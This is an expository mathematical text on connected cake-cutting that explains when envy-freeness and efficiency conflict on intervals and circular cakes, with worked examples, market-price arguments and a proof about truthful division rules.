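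Call the new interval J and the old interval that contains it I. Suppose person i receives J in the new division and had the share Aᵢ in the old one. Then

vᵢ(J) < vᵢ(I) ≤ vᵢ(Aᵢ).

The first inequality holds because person i values the part of I that J leaves out. The second holds because the old division was envy-free. So person i is worse off under the new division, which means it can't make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

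Suppose someone proposes moving the cuts in the last example from 4/11 and 8/11 (about 0.36 and 0.73) to 0.4 and 0.7. The new middle piece lies inside the old one. It is worth 0.3 to Ann, 0.25 to Ben and 0.35 to Cara, which is less than each of them had before, so whoever gets it will object.

The theorem needs a cake with two ends. On a circle, all the cuts can move in the same direction, so there may be no new interval inside an old one.

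Whether the proof needs everywhere-positive values depends on the definition of efficiency. In his original column, Gale rejected a division only if another was strictly better for *everyone*. Under that definition, the proof works without everywhere-positive values, because the person who receives J doesn't gain. Barbanel and colleagues describe positivity as an implicit assumption of Gale's result, but it is needed only for the stronger version, where a division is also rejected if one person could gain while nobody lost.

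If every part of the cake has value to everyone, the two definitions agree, because someone who has gained can give a thin slice to a neighbour, who can pass a thinner one to the next person, until everyone has gained a little. Barbanel and colleagues also allow stretches that are worthless to everybody, since shrinking these to a point affects no one.

### What Gale's theorem leaves open

Together, the two theorems guarantee a connected division that is both envy-free and efficient among connected divisions, but there can be more than one. On the cake that Ann, Ben and Cara are sharing, at least three pairs of cuts give envy-free divisions with Ben on the left, Ann in the middle and Cara on the right.

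| Cuts | Ann's value | Ben's value | Cara's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/11 and 8/11 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.409 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2/7 and 5/7 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

By Gale's theorem, moving from one row to another always helps someone and hurts someone else, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than envy or efficiency.

Gale's theorem also does not cover scattered pieces. On the cake with chocolate at both ends, it shows that the midpoint cut is efficient among connected divisions, even though both people would gain from a scattered division.

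Connected pieces can be fully efficient, as they are in all three divisions in the table. The proof uses a weighted total of Ann's value plus two thirds of Ben's and two thirds of Cara's. A unit of length from the left half adds 1 to this total if it goes to Ann or Ben, but only 1/3 if it goes to Cara. A unit from the right half adds 1 if it goes to Ann or Cara, but only 1/3 if it goes to Ben. No division, connected or not, can therefore have a total above 1. The three divisions all reach 1 because Ben's piece lies in the left half and Cara's in the right. Any division that was better for somebody and worse for nobody would have a total above 1, so none exists.

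### Equal values for two people

One natural way to choose among envy-free divisions is to require that the division be equitable, meaning that everyone gets the same fraction of the cake by their own measure. When two people both value every part of the cake, they can always have a connected division that is envy-free, equitable, and efficient among connected divisions. Brams and colleagues credit this result to Michael Jones, and Barbanel and colleagues give a short proof.

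As a cut slides from 0 to 1, Ann's value for the part to its left rises from 0 to 1, while Ben's value for the part to its right falls from 1 to 0, so the two values are equal at exactly one point. If this common value is at least 1/2, Ann gets the left piece and Ben the right. If it is less than 1/2, Ann gets the right piece and Ben the left, and their values are again equal but now above 1/2. Either way, each person has at least half the cake by their own measure, so neither envies the other. By Gale's theorem, the division is therefore also efficient among those made with a single cut.

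On the cake with vanilla on the left and chocolate on the right, a cut at x gives both people equal value when 4x/3 = 1 − x. The cut is then at x = 3/7, and each person values their piece at 4/7.

In *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, Brams and colleagues propose a cut they consider fairer. Once each person has a piece worth half the cake to them, the stretch between the two halving points, 3/8 and 1/2, is left over. Cutting this stretch at 7/16 gives each person half of it by their own measure. Ann then has 7/12 of the cake by her measure, and Ben has 9/16 by his. The paper argues that Ann should gain more because she values the leftover more.

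They also point out that the equal-value cut rewards lying. Suppose Ann reports that almost all her value lies at the two ends of the cake, but still gives 3/8 as her halving point. The stretch between 3/8 and 1/2 now appears almost worthless to her, so the referee moves the cut nearly to 1/2 to make the reported values equal. Ann gets almost all the vanilla, which is really worth nearly 2/3 to her, instead of the 4/7 she would get by reporting honestly.

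With three people, there may be no connected, envy-free division in which they all value their own pieces equally, even if everyone values every part of the cake. In an example from the same paper, Ann's density is 2 at both ends of the cake and falls steadily to 0 at the midpoint. Ben's falls from 3/2 at the ends to 1/2 at the midpoint, and Cara values the cake evenly. In every connected, envy-free division, Ann and Ben get the end pieces and Cara gets the middle.

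The end pieces must have the same length, x, or the owner of the shorter one would envy the owner of the longer one. Ann's piece is then worth 2x − 2x² to her, and Ben's is worth 3x/2 − x² to him. The difference, x(1/2 − x), is always positive because the middle piece leaves each end piece less than half the cake. Cuts at about 0.269 and 0.662 give all three people an equal value of 0.393, but Ann then envies Ben, whose longer end piece is worth about 0.45 to her.

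Barbanel and colleagues show that two people can divide a cake in a way that is both envy-free and efficient among connected divisions, even if some parts of the cake are worthless to one of them. One can start from the equal-value cut and, if moving it would help one person without hurting the other (perhaps after they swap pieces), move it as far as possible in that direction. Each person still gets at least half the cake by their own measure.

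But the values may no longer be equal. On Hill's cake where Ben wants only the two outer quarters, the equal-value cut is at the midpoint. Moving it as far as possible leaves Ann with 3/4 and Ben with 1/2.

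## Cakes with parts that some people do not want

On Hill's cake, Ben had no use for the middle half, so Ann could take it without making him worse off. He still had half the cake by his own measure, so he envied nobody. With two people, improving an envy-free division never creates envy, because each of them still has at least half. With three people, it can create envy, because when two of them share a stretch that the third doesn't want, one of them may end up with a piece that the third envies. Barbanel and colleagues constructed a cake on which every connected envy-free division has this problem.

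### A worthless sixth

| | 0 to 1/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Ben | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Cara | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Ben and Cara value the cake evenly. Ann agrees with them about the last two thirds, but the first sixth is worth twice as much to her as to them, and the second sixth is worth nothing to her.

In a connected envy-free division, Ben's and Cara's pieces must have the same length, d, because both judge pieces by length. Ann's piece can't be longer than theirs, so d is at least 1/3.

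Suppose d is more than 1/3. Then Ann's piece is shorter than a third of the cake, and she values it at no more than 1/3, wherever it lies. But at least one of the other two pieces lies entirely to the right of 1/3, where Ann also judges by length. She values that piece at d, so she envies its owner. The cuts must therefore be at 1/3 and 2/3. With those cuts, all three people value every piece at 1/3, so nobody minds which piece they get.

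If the cuts move to 1/6 and 7/12, and the pieces go from left to right to Ann, Ben and Cara, then Ann still has 1/3, while Ben and Cara have 5/12 each. Ben and Cara have gained without Ann losing anything, so the only envy-free cuts are not efficient among connected divisions.

In the new division, Ann envies Cara, whose piece she values at 5/12. She doesn't envy Ben, because part of his piece is worthless to her. If we left the second cut at 2/3 instead, Ben would get the whole of the unwanted sixth. Ann would then value all three pieces at 1/3 and envy no one, but Cara would envy Ben because he would have half the cake.

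Barbanel and colleagues extend the example to any larger number n of people. The first two segments then each have length 1/(2n). Ann values the first at 1/n and the second at nothing, and everyone else values the whole cake evenly.

### The step that fails in Gale's proof

The proof of Gale's theorem relied on finding a new interval strictly inside an old one. The person who received the new interval had to be worse off, because they valued the part of the old interval that it left out.

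In the move from thirds to the new cuts, Ann's is the only such interval. Her new piece, from 0 to 1/6, lies inside the old piece from 0 to 1/3. But the part it leaves out is worth nothing to her, so the strict inequality in the proof becomes an equality.

The rest of the proof still works and shows that Ann doesn't gain. No connected division is therefore better for all three people, so the thirds remain efficient in the weaker sense that Gale used in his original column.

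### What one more cut buys

If Ann can use two separate pieces, a third cut removes the conflict. She gets the first sixth and the stretch from 5/9 to 11/18. Ben gets everything between her two pieces, and Cara gets the rest. The table shows how much each person values each share, in eighteenths of the cake, with their own share in bold.

| | Ann's share: 0 to 1/6 and 5/9 to 11/18 | Ben's share: 1/6 to 5/9 | Cara's share: 11/18 to 1 |
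|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **7** | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | **7** | 7 |
| Cara | 4 | 7 | **7** |

Nobody envies anyone, and everyone has 7/18 of the cake instead of the 6/18 that they get from thirds.

We can check that this division is fully efficient by finding prices at which an equal-income market produces it. Each person gets 7 coins. The first sixth of the cake costs 6 coins, and each eighteenth after that costs 1 coin. Ann spends her coins on the first sixth and one eighteenth, and Ben and Cara each spend theirs on seven eighteenths.

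Ann gets 1/18 of value per coin from the first sixth and from anything to the right of 1/3, but nothing from the second sixth. Ben and Cara get 1/18 per coin everywhere except in the first sixth, where they get half as much. So each person buys only the parts that give them the most value per coin. No other division, however many cuts it uses, would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

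Ann's extra stretch is only an eighteenth of the cake's length, but it makes the trade possible. Ben and Cara take the sixth she doesn't want, and in return they give her enough of the rest to stop her envying Cara. If the pieces must be connected, they can't give her anything in return, because Ben's piece lies between hers and anything else she values.

For n people, the same method gives everyone 1/n + 1/(2n²) with one extra cut. That is a sixth more than 1/n when n is 3, but only a twentieth more when n is 10.

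### Seven slices

The next cake, from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, has a more complicated pattern of unwanted parts. Each slice has value to only one person, and each person values the whole cake at 7.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 | Slice 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

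If people can use scattered pieces, each person can get everything they value. Ann takes slices 1, 3 and 5, Ben takes slice 6, and Cara takes the other three.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, however, use their connected model, in which a share is worth only as much as its best interval. Slices 1, 3 and 5 are then worth 3 to Ann instead of 7. On the three-segment cake, Ann's extra stretch would be useless to her, and she would envy Cara again. Since nobody gains from a scattered share in this model, we need to consider only connected divisions.

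Ben must get some of slice 6, or he envies whoever has it. Efficiency then requires that he get all of it, because the others don't want it. His piece separates slice 7 from the first five slices, so Cara's piece must be on one side or the other.

If Cara is to the left of Ben and her piece is worth 2 or less to her, she could move to slice 7 and get 3 without hurting anyone, so the division isn't efficient. If her piece is worth more than 2 to her, it includes parts of both slice 2 and slice 4, and therefore all of slice 3. That slice is worth 3 to Ann, who can get at most 2 from what is left, so Ann envies Cara.

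If Cara is to the right of Ben, she gets a value of at most 3. Ann must be on the left, since nothing on the right has value to her. Efficiency requires Ann to get all of the first five slices, because Ben has no use for them. But Ann's piece then includes slices 2 and 4, which are together worth 4 to Cara, so Cara envies Ann.

Every case ends in envy or inefficiency. Leaving cake unassigned doesn't help, because an improved division can use any unassigned part. The argument also doesn't depend on the lengths of the slices. If we make each slice's length proportional to its value, all three people have piecewise-uniform values, and the conflict remains.

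The cake has connected envy-free divisions. In one of them, Ann gets the first three slices and half of the fourth, Ben gets the rest of slice 4 and slices 5 and 6, and Cara gets slice 7. Cara values Ann's piece at 3, the same as her own. Slice 5 is wasted in Ben's piece, though it is worth 2 to Ann. Ann can't have it without also taking the rest of slice 4, which would make Cara envy her. For the same reason, Ann's piece is worth at most 5 to her in every connected envy-free division.

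If people can use scattered pieces, each extra cut up to the fourth helps somebody, and with six cuts everyone gets all the cake they want. All the divisions in this table are envy-free.

| Cuts | Ann's slices | Ben's slices | Cara's slices | Values (Ann, Ben, Cara) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 and half of 4 | half of 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 5, 7, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4, 5, 7 | 5, 7, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 6 | 4, 7 | 7, 7, 5 |
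| 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 2, 4, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |

### Markets that sell only intervals

When people can buy disconnected pieces, an equal-income market always has prices at which everyone's purchases exactly make up the cake. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai use the seven-slice cake to show that such prices may not exist when each person must buy a single interval.

An equilibrium would be envy-free and efficient among connected divisions, for the same reasons as in a market with scattered pieces. No division of the seven-slice cake has both properties, so no prices can produce an equilibrium.

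This argument assumes that people don't pay for cake that adds no value to their share. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai showed that Weller's original definition allows such purchases as long as nobody can afford a more valuable share. Under that weaker definition, the seven-slice cake has an equilibrium with connected pieces. Suppose each person has 10 coins and the prices are as follows.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 | Slice 7 |
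|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in coins | 0 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

These prices support the two-cut division in the previous table, in which each piece costs 10 coins. Ben has everything he wants. To get more than 5, Ann would need parts of slices 1 and 5 and everything between them, which costs more than 11 coins. To get more than 3 from the left side, Cara would need all of slice 3 and more than three quarters of slices 2 and 4 taken together, which costs more than 10. An interval that runs from slice 4 into slice 7 includes slices 5 and 6, which already cost 9.

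But Ben spends 4 of his 10 coins on cake that is worthless to him. If he bought only slice 6, half of slice 4 and all of slice 5 would go unsold. So in every equilibrium, someone wastes money.

### A short booking in the wrong place

Unwanted parts can cause the same conflict when each person wants a single unbroken stretch. Say a room is free for eleven hours. Ann and Ben each want as long a booking as possible and don't care when it starts. Cara wants only the fourth and fifth hours.

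In an envy-free division, Cara's booking can't be the first or the last of the day. It would have to last at least four hours to give her enough of the time she wants, and Ann and Ben would then have less than four hours each and envy her. So her booking must come between theirs, and theirs must be equally long. In an efficient division, she holds no time outside the two hours she wants, because one of the others could use it. The booking before hers is therefore at most five hours long and the one after it is at least six, so they can't be equal. The only way to avoid envy is to make Cara keep the room after she has finished with it.

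Igarashi and Peters (2018), in *Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Connectivity Constraints*, use these values for eleven items in a row that cannot be split. Exact envy-freeness is often impossible with whole items, so they tolerate envy that would disappear if the envied person gave up one item from the end of their bundle. Even this weaker condition conflicts with efficiency here. If Ann or Ben held both of the items that Cara wants, she would still envy that person after the loss of one. In an efficient division, one of Ann and Ben therefore gets at most the first four items and the other gets at least the last six, so the first would still envy the second after the loss of one item.

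There is probably no simple way to recognise which rows of items cause this problem. Igarashi and Peters prove that deciding whether a row has a connected division that passes both tests is NP-hard, even if every person values each item at either 0 or 1. This means that no fast method exists unless many famously difficult problems also have one. The conflict disappears if everyone has the same additive values, because every division then gives the same total value and none can make one person better off without making another worse off.

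### Parts that are almost worthless

All these examples depend on people valuing some parts of the cake at exactly zero. If they give even a tiny positive value to those parts, Gale's theorem applies again, and every connected envy-free division is efficient among connected divisions. But the division itself may hardly change.

On the three-segment cake, let Ann value the second sixth at a small amount δ and the first sixth at 1/3 − δ, so that the first third is still worth 1/3 to her. The earlier argument about lengths still works, so the only envy-free cuts are still at 1/3 and 2/3. The division that was inefficient when δ was zero is now efficient.

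If δ is 0.001 and the cuts move to 1/6 and 7/12, Ann would lose a thousandth of the cake, and Ben and Cara would each gain about 83 thousandths. The division into thirds passes the test because of Ann's loss, although the others could gain almost as much as before.

A third cut also remains useful as long as δ is less than 1/6. If we make Ann's extra stretch slightly longer, everyone gets 7/18 − δ/3, which is then more than 1/3. When δ reaches 1/6, Ann values the cake evenly, as Ben and Cara do, so they have nothing to gain from trading. The benefit of the extra cut therefore shrinks gradually as Ann's tastes approach the others', while the verdict on the thirds changes as soon as δ is above zero.

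Something similar happens with the seven-slice cake if every zero in its table is replaced with 0.01 and the first cut moves from the middle of slice 4 to 49% of the way through it. Cara then values Ann's piece at exactly 3, the same as her own. The division is envy-free and therefore, by Gale's theorem, efficient among connected divisions. Yet Ben still holds slice 5, which is worth 0.01 to him and 2 to Ann.

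This happens on every cake where the two requirements conflict. We can replace the zeros with tiny values, choose a connected envy-free division, and let the tiny values shrink to zero. As in the existence proof for three people, some sequence of these divisions has an envy-free limit. (*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) uses the same kind of argument to get from almost envy-free divisions to an exact one.) Since no division of the original cake meets both requirements, some other division makes somebody better off than the limit does and nobody worse off. When the tiny values are small enough, switching to that division still gives nearly the same gain, and any loss to the others is close to zero.

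How much exact zeros matter depends on the purpose of efficiency. Tiny values are enough if the aim is to ensure that every proposed change meets an objection, but they make almost no difference if the aim is to avoid waste. Exact zeros are also more natural for some goods than for others. An hour after a deadline may be worth nothing to someone, but an owner can usually use or sell a strip of land.

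Even with two people, a division can be efficient among connected divisions and still be wasteful. Arzi, Aumann and Dombb (2011), in *Throw One's Cake — and Eat It Too*, describe a chocolate cake with a narrow line of candies across the middle. Ann values the chocolate evenly and ignores the candies, while Ben wants only the candies. The only connected envy-free division cuts the cake, and the line of candies, in half. Moving the cut slightly toward Ann's side would double the value of Ben's piece to him and reduce Ann's value very little, but she would then envy his longer piece.

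Their remedy is to throw some cake away. The referee moves the cut to the left of the candies and discards enough cake from the right-hand end to make the two pieces equally long. Ben then gets all the candies, while Ann loses only a little chocolate and has no reason to envy him.

For larger groups, Arzi and colleagues construct cakes on which discarding a single piece doubles the value that all but two people receive and leaves those two no worse off. This is possible only because the pieces must be connected. If people could receive scattered pieces, the referee could divide the discarded part in an envy-free way and add it to their shares, leaving everyone at least as well off.

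## Circular cakes

Envy-freeness can conflict with efficiency among connected divisions of a circular cake even when everyone values every part of it, whereas on an interval the two conflict only if somebody finds part of the cake worthless.

Some goods are circular, such as an island's shoreline or a daily rota that covers all 24 hours. Thomson (2006), in *Children crying at birthday parties. Why?*, describes vendors of ice cream and souvenirs who divide the road around a lake into territories. A circular cake, which most authors call a pie, is the interval from 0 to 1 with its ends joined. A connected piece is an arc, which may run through the point where the ends meet.

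Dividing a circle among n people takes n cuts, one more than an interval needs. The cuts have to run outward from the centre. Jones (2007), in *Some Recent Results on Pie Cutting*, points out that parallel cuts across an island would give a vendor in the middle two separate stretches of shore.

The first cut turns the circle into an interval, so the existence theorem for intervals applies. As Thomson notes, an envy-free division into arcs exists for every position of the first cut.

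This freedom can remove a conflict. Suppose we join the ends of the cake on which the second sixth was worthless to Ann. She can then take the arc from 17/18 through the join to 1/6, while Ben takes the arc from 1/6 to 5/9 and Cara takes the arc from 5/9 to 17/18. Each of them values their own arc at 7/18 and envies nobody, and the prices that worked for the scattered division show that this one is fully efficient too. Ann needed two separate pieces to get that much on the interval, but on the circle those pieces can form a single arc.

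### Gale's question

In the column that contains his theorem about intervals, Gale asked whether three people can always divide a pie into arcs so that nobody envies anyone else and no other division into arcs is better for someone and worse for no one.

His proof for intervals needs a new piece that lies strictly inside an old one. On a circle, such a piece may not exist, because all the cuts can shift in the same direction.

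Suppose Ann's value density is 3/2 on the half of the circle from 0 to 1/2 and 1/2 on the other half, and Ben's is the reverse. If the cuts are at 1/4 and 3/4, both people value both arcs at 1/2, so neither envies the other. Moving both cuts back by a quarter of the circle, to 0 and 1/2, gives each person the half they prefer, which they value at 3/4. Each new arc overlaps both old arcs, so it lies inside neither.

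So an envy-free division of a circle can be inefficient even if everyone values every part. That doesn't settle Gale's question, because another envy-free division may be efficient. In this example, the division with cuts at 0 and 1/2 is both envy-free and efficient.

### Two people and two rotating knives

The answer to Gale's question is yes for two people, and Barbanel and colleagues give a procedure for finding such a division. Ann holds two knives over the pie so that both arcs are worth 1/2 to her. She turns the knives all the way round, keeping both arcs worth 1/2 to her. Ben watches the whole turn, then picks the position where one of the arcs was worth the most to him. He gets that arc, and Ann gets the other.

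Ann doesn't envy Ben, because she values both arcs at 1/2. Ben doesn't envy Ann, because he took the arc he preferred.

To prove efficiency, assume that both people value every part of the pie, and suppose that some other division into arcs is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Ann has at least 1/2 in that division. If she has more, we can move one cut until she has exactly 1/2, which gives Ben more. Either way, we reach a division in which Ann has exactly 1/2 and Ben has more than the arc he picked. But Ann's knives passed through that division during the turn, so Ben could have picked it, which contradicts his having picked the arc he valued most.

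On the pie where Ann and Ben prefer opposite halves, the shortest arc worth 1/2 to Ann has length 1/3 and lies entirely in the half she prefers. If Ann turns the knives, Ben leaves her such an arc and takes the rest, which is worth 5/6 to him. If Ben turns them, she gets 5/6 and he gets 1/2. Both divisions are envy-free and efficient, but whoever turns the knives honestly gets only 1/2, even though the division that gives each person 3/4 is also envy-free and efficient.

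Ann might try to get more by secretly keeping the arcs at 1/3 and 2/3. She gains if Ben picks the smaller arc and loses if he picks the larger one. (Thomson proves that, for two people, a truthful rule that always picks an efficient division of a pie must give the whole pie to the same person every time.)

If some stretch is worthless to Ann, one position of the first knife may allow many positions of the second. Barbanel and colleagues have her jump the second knife across such a stretch and let Ben choose either end. They also prove existence without using knives or assuming anything about worthless stretches. From the envy-free divisions into two arcs, they choose one with the largest sum of values. Any improvement would still give each person at least 1/2, so it would also be envy-free and have a larger sum, which is impossible.

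A circle also helps two people with unequal claims. Suppose Ann is entitled to a quarter of an interval and Ben to three quarters. Ann wants only the middle fifth, and Ben values the whole interval evenly. With one cut, Ann's piece must run from one end into the middle to give her a quarter of the value, so Ben gets at most 55%. If the ends are joined, Ann can take a twentieth of the circle from the part she wants and leave Ben the other 95% in one piece.

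Jones reports a theorem that two cuts are always enough to divide a circular cake between two people, whatever shares they are entitled to. Suppose Ann is entitled to a share p and Ben to the rest, and an arc that is always worth p to Ann turns once round the circle. If it turns at a steady pace by her measure, its average value to Ben is also p. Its value to him changes continuously, so at some position it is exactly p. Ann takes the arc at that position, and Ben values the rest at 1 − p.

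### When values do not add up

The rotating-knife proof depends on additive values. With additivity, any arc that Ann considers as good as the rest of the pie is worth 1/2 to her, so she is equally happy throughout the rotation. Without it, she may like both arcs better at some moments than at others.

Thomson allows any preferences that change continuously with the cuts, as long as people always prefer a larger arc to a smaller one inside it. For example, a vendor might get little from a beach or a town alone but a great deal from both together. Thomson uses a diagram to show that when two people have such preferences, there may be no division into arcs that is both envy-free and efficient.

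A numerical example can have the same effect. Suppose Ann and Ben each like any half of the circle as much as the opposite half, but how much they like the two halves depends on the direction of the cut. The table gives their ratings of their own arcs in four divisions.

| Division | Ann's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Halves centred north and south | 5 | 3 |
| Halves centred east and west | 3 | 5 |
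| Ann has 60%, centred east; Ben has 40%, centred west | 6 | 4 |
| Ann has 40%, centred north; Ben has 60%, centred south | 4 | 6 |

Anyone with less than half the circle envies the other person, so the envy-free divisions are exactly those into equal halves. As the cut turns from the first direction to the second, let Ann's rating fall from 5 to 3 before Ben's starts to rise from 3 to 5, and let the reverse happen as it turns on. One of them then always has a rating of 3, and the other never has more than 5. When Ben has 3, both would prefer the third division. When Ann has 3, both would prefer the fourth. So every envy-free division is inefficient. (We can rate the remaining arcs so that a larger arc always beats the arcs inside it.)

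Thomson also shows that one person with additive values is enough to avoid the problem. If that person turns the knives, the proof of efficiency still holds, because it doesn't require Ben's values to be additive.

### Three people

With three people, rotating knives can still prevent envy. In a procedure that Barbanel and colleagues describe, Ann turns three knives around the cake, keeping all three arcs at 1/3 by her measure. Ben calls "stop" when two arcs tie as his favourites. This must happen by the time each arc reaches the place where the next one began, because a different arc then covers the part of the cake he favoured at the start. Cara chooses an arc first, then Ben, then Ann. Cara gets her favourite, Ben gets one of his two favourites, and Ann values all three arcs equally.

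The result may be inefficient, and for some pies every envy-free division is inefficient. According to Brams, Pruhs and Woeginger (2007), in *07261 Abstracts Collection*, an early counterexample by Barbanel and Brams used four people and stretches that only some of them valued. That left open whether Gale's result would hold for pies when everyone values every stretch, as it does for an interval under the same condition.

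A circular cake can't always be divided into connected pieces in a way that is both envy-free and efficient. Stromquist's *A Pie That Can't Be Cut Fairly (revised for DSP)* (2007) gives an example with three people whose values are all nearly uniform. In 2009, Barbanel and colleagues published examples for every number of people from three up.

### A nearly uniform pie for n people

The construction is easiest to follow on a circle of length n, where each person's fair share is about one unit long and worth about 1. It uses two tiny numbers, C = n⁻⁸ and ε = n⁻¹⁶.

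Each person has a window, a stretch in which a unit of length is normally worth 1 to them. Outside it, a unit is worth 1 − n⁻⁴. Person 1's window runs from 0 to 2. Every other person i's window runs from i − 7/6 to i + 10/6, continuing past the joining point if necessary.

Each person i except person 1 also has a bonus cell, from i + 7/6 to i + 8/6, worth an extra C to them. Person 1 instead has eight small adjustments to the value of her window, each spread evenly over a sixth of a unit.

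| Stretch, in sixths of a unit | Adjustment to person 1's value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +C − ε |
| 2 to 3 | −C |
| 3 to 4 | +C |
| 4 to 5 | −C + ε |
| 7 to 8 | −C + ε |
| 8 to 9 | +C |
| 9 to 10 | −C |
| 11 to 12 | +C − ε |

The adjustments cancel over the arcs from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, but add up to 2ε over the arc from 1/2 to 3/2.

Suppose every arc has length 1, person 1's starts at 0, and the others follow in order. Nobody envies anyone, but the division is inefficient, because turning all the cuts forward by half a unit gives person 1 an extra 2ε and leaves nobody worse off. After the turn, everyone except person 1 is envious, because their bonus cells lie in the next person's arc.

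Barbanel and colleagues prove that no other division avoids both problems. Suppose some division into arcs is envy-free and efficient among such divisions. Its shape is then very restricted:

1. Every arc is longer than 1 − n⁻⁴. Each person must have at least 1/n of the pie by their own measure, and no arc is worth more than C above its length.
2. The values that people place on their own arcs add up to at least n. Otherwise, we could start at 0 and give each person in turn an arc as long as their current value. Each new arc would lie in its owner's window and be worth exactly its length, and the last person could have the cake left over.
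3. The parts of arcs that lie outside their owners' windows have a total length of at most n⁻³. Each unit there costs n⁻⁴, and the extra value available to make up for it is at most nC.
4. The arcs therefore follow the order of the windows: 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nobody has any of their own bonus cell, because that would push person 1's arc too far past the end of her window.
5. Without the bonus cells, only person 1 can have an arc worth more than its length. Since the values add up to at least n, her arc must be worth at least its length.

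Because of the adjustments, person 1's arc can meet the last condition only if it starts at 0, ends at 2, or runs almost exactly from 1/2 to 3/2. In the third case, the arc has at most 2ε to spare, and moving either end uses up 6C of that per unit of length. Since ε = C², the ends can be off by at most 2ε/(6C) = C/3 in total.

Suppose person 1's arc starts at 0. Everyone else values both their own arc and the next person's by length, so the next person's arc can't be longer without causing envy. The lengths therefore never increase from person 2 around to person 1. If they are all equal, the half-unit turn is an improvement, so the division isn't efficient.

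If the arcs aren't all equal, person 1's arc has length 1 − t, with t above 0, and person 2's is longer than 1. Person 1 values her own arc at 1 − t. Person 2's arc includes the stretch from 1 − t to 2 − t, which person 1 values at 1 − 6(C − ε)t. That is more than 1 − t, so person 1 envies person 2. (The preprint has a plus sign instead of the minus sign in this value, but the conclusion is the same.) If person 1's arc ends at 2, the argument is the mirror image.

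In the remaining case, her arc runs almost exactly from 1/2 to 3/2. Everyone else has their bonus cell in the next person's arc, so that arc must be at least C shorter than their own. Going backwards from person 1, the other arcs are longer than hers by at least C, 2C, ..., (n − 1)C. The average length is 1, so her arc is no longer than 1 − (n − 1)C/2, which is at most 1 − C. But its length can differ from 1 by at most C/3, so this case is impossible too.

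### How large the conflict is

The violations are very small. With three people, C is 1/6,561 and ε is about 1/43,000,000. In the envy-free division into equal arcs, the half-unit turn would raise person 1's value by about one part in 21 million. After the turn, each of the other two would envy someone by one part in 6,561.

This is partly because the last step of the proof requires ε to be less than 3C² for three people. Even with other choices of C and ε, the gain from turning the cuts is therefore at most about the square of the envy that the turn creates.

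Barbanel and colleagues say that the discrepancies on Stromquist's pie are also very small, and that they don't know whether any pie has much larger ones. The question still appears to be open.

Envy-freeness conflicts much more visibly with equal values. Barbanel and colleagues give an example with six segments of equal length, which Ann values equally. Ben values the second segment at 1/36 and Cara values the fifth at 1/36, and each values the other five at 7/36 apiece.

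Suppose a division into arcs is envy-free and all three people value their own arcs equally. If Ann's arc avoided Ben's poor segment, he would value it more than she did, and so more than his own. The same is true of Cara and her poor segment. Ann's arc must therefore include parts of both poor segments and the two whole segments between them on one side. Ben and Cara each value those two segments together at 7/18, so each needs an arc at least two segments long to avoid envying Ann. But Ann's arc is longer than two segments, so the three arcs don't fit in the pie. In one division where each person values their own arc at 7/19, Ben and Cara each value Ann's arc at about 4% of the pie more than their own.

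The conflict between envy-freeness and efficiency can be much larger on an interval, as the cake with the worthless sixth showed. On a circle, the shape alone is enough to cause the conflict, but in the known examples where everyone values every part of the cake, the losses are too small to measure when dividing a real shoreline.

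## Two people who each want the cake up to some point

The conflicts in the last few sections arise even when the referee knows everyone's true values. If people have to report their values, it can be hard to get them to report truthfully, even when the cake is very simple.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine, and each has a job with a deadline. Ann values every minute before her deadline equally and has no use for the machine afterwards, so she wants only the interval [0, a]. Ben likewise wants only [0, b]. Each has to report only one number, the deadline.

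In this section, a piece's value to a person is the length of cake in it that they want, rather than that length as a fraction of all the cake they want. This rescales each person's values without changing how they rank pieces.

### Why the order has to flip

Bei and colleagues prove that no rule that always gives out the whole cake in two connected pieces can be both truthful and envy-free, even when each person wants the cake only up to some point. The theorem doesn't assume that the rule is efficient.

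Suppose such a rule exists, and both people report the same deadline, x. To avoid envy, the cut must be at x/2. One person gets [0, x/2] and the other gets the rest, including the cake after x, which neither asked for. Say Ann gets the left piece.

Suppose Ben's true deadline is y, which is later than x, while Ann's is still x. If Ben reported x, he would get everything from x/2 onwards, which is worth y − x/2 to him. A truthful rule must give him at least as much when he reports y, so Ann gets at most x/2 of the cake between 0 and y. She needs that much from [0, x] alone to avoid envy, so she can't have the right-hand piece, which would include the cake from x to y. Ann therefore gets the left-hand piece, and the cut stays at x/2.

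Finally, suppose both people report y, so the cut is at y/2. If Ann got the left piece here too, she would have had a reason to lie in the previous case, because reporting y instead of x would have given her [0, y/2], which is worth more than x/2 to her. So Ann must get the right piece when both report y.

The left-right order therefore flips between any two deadlines that both people might report. Given three such deadlines, x < y < z, the order flips between x and y and flips back between y and z, so it is the same at x and z. But it must also flip between x and z, a contradiction.

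The proof needs all three deadlines. If the only possible deadlines are 0.4 and 0.6, the referee can ignore Ben's report and use this rule:

| Ann's report | Ann's piece | Ben's piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | [0, 0.2] | [0.2, 1] |
| 0.6 | [0.3, 1] | [0, 0.3] |

If Ann reports her deadline honestly, she gets exactly half of what she wants. If she lies, her value falls from 0.2 to 0.1 when her deadline is 0.4, or from 0.3 to 0.2 when it is 0.6. Ben can't affect the result, and he gets at least half of what he wants in all four cases. Adding any third deadline makes a rule like this impossible.

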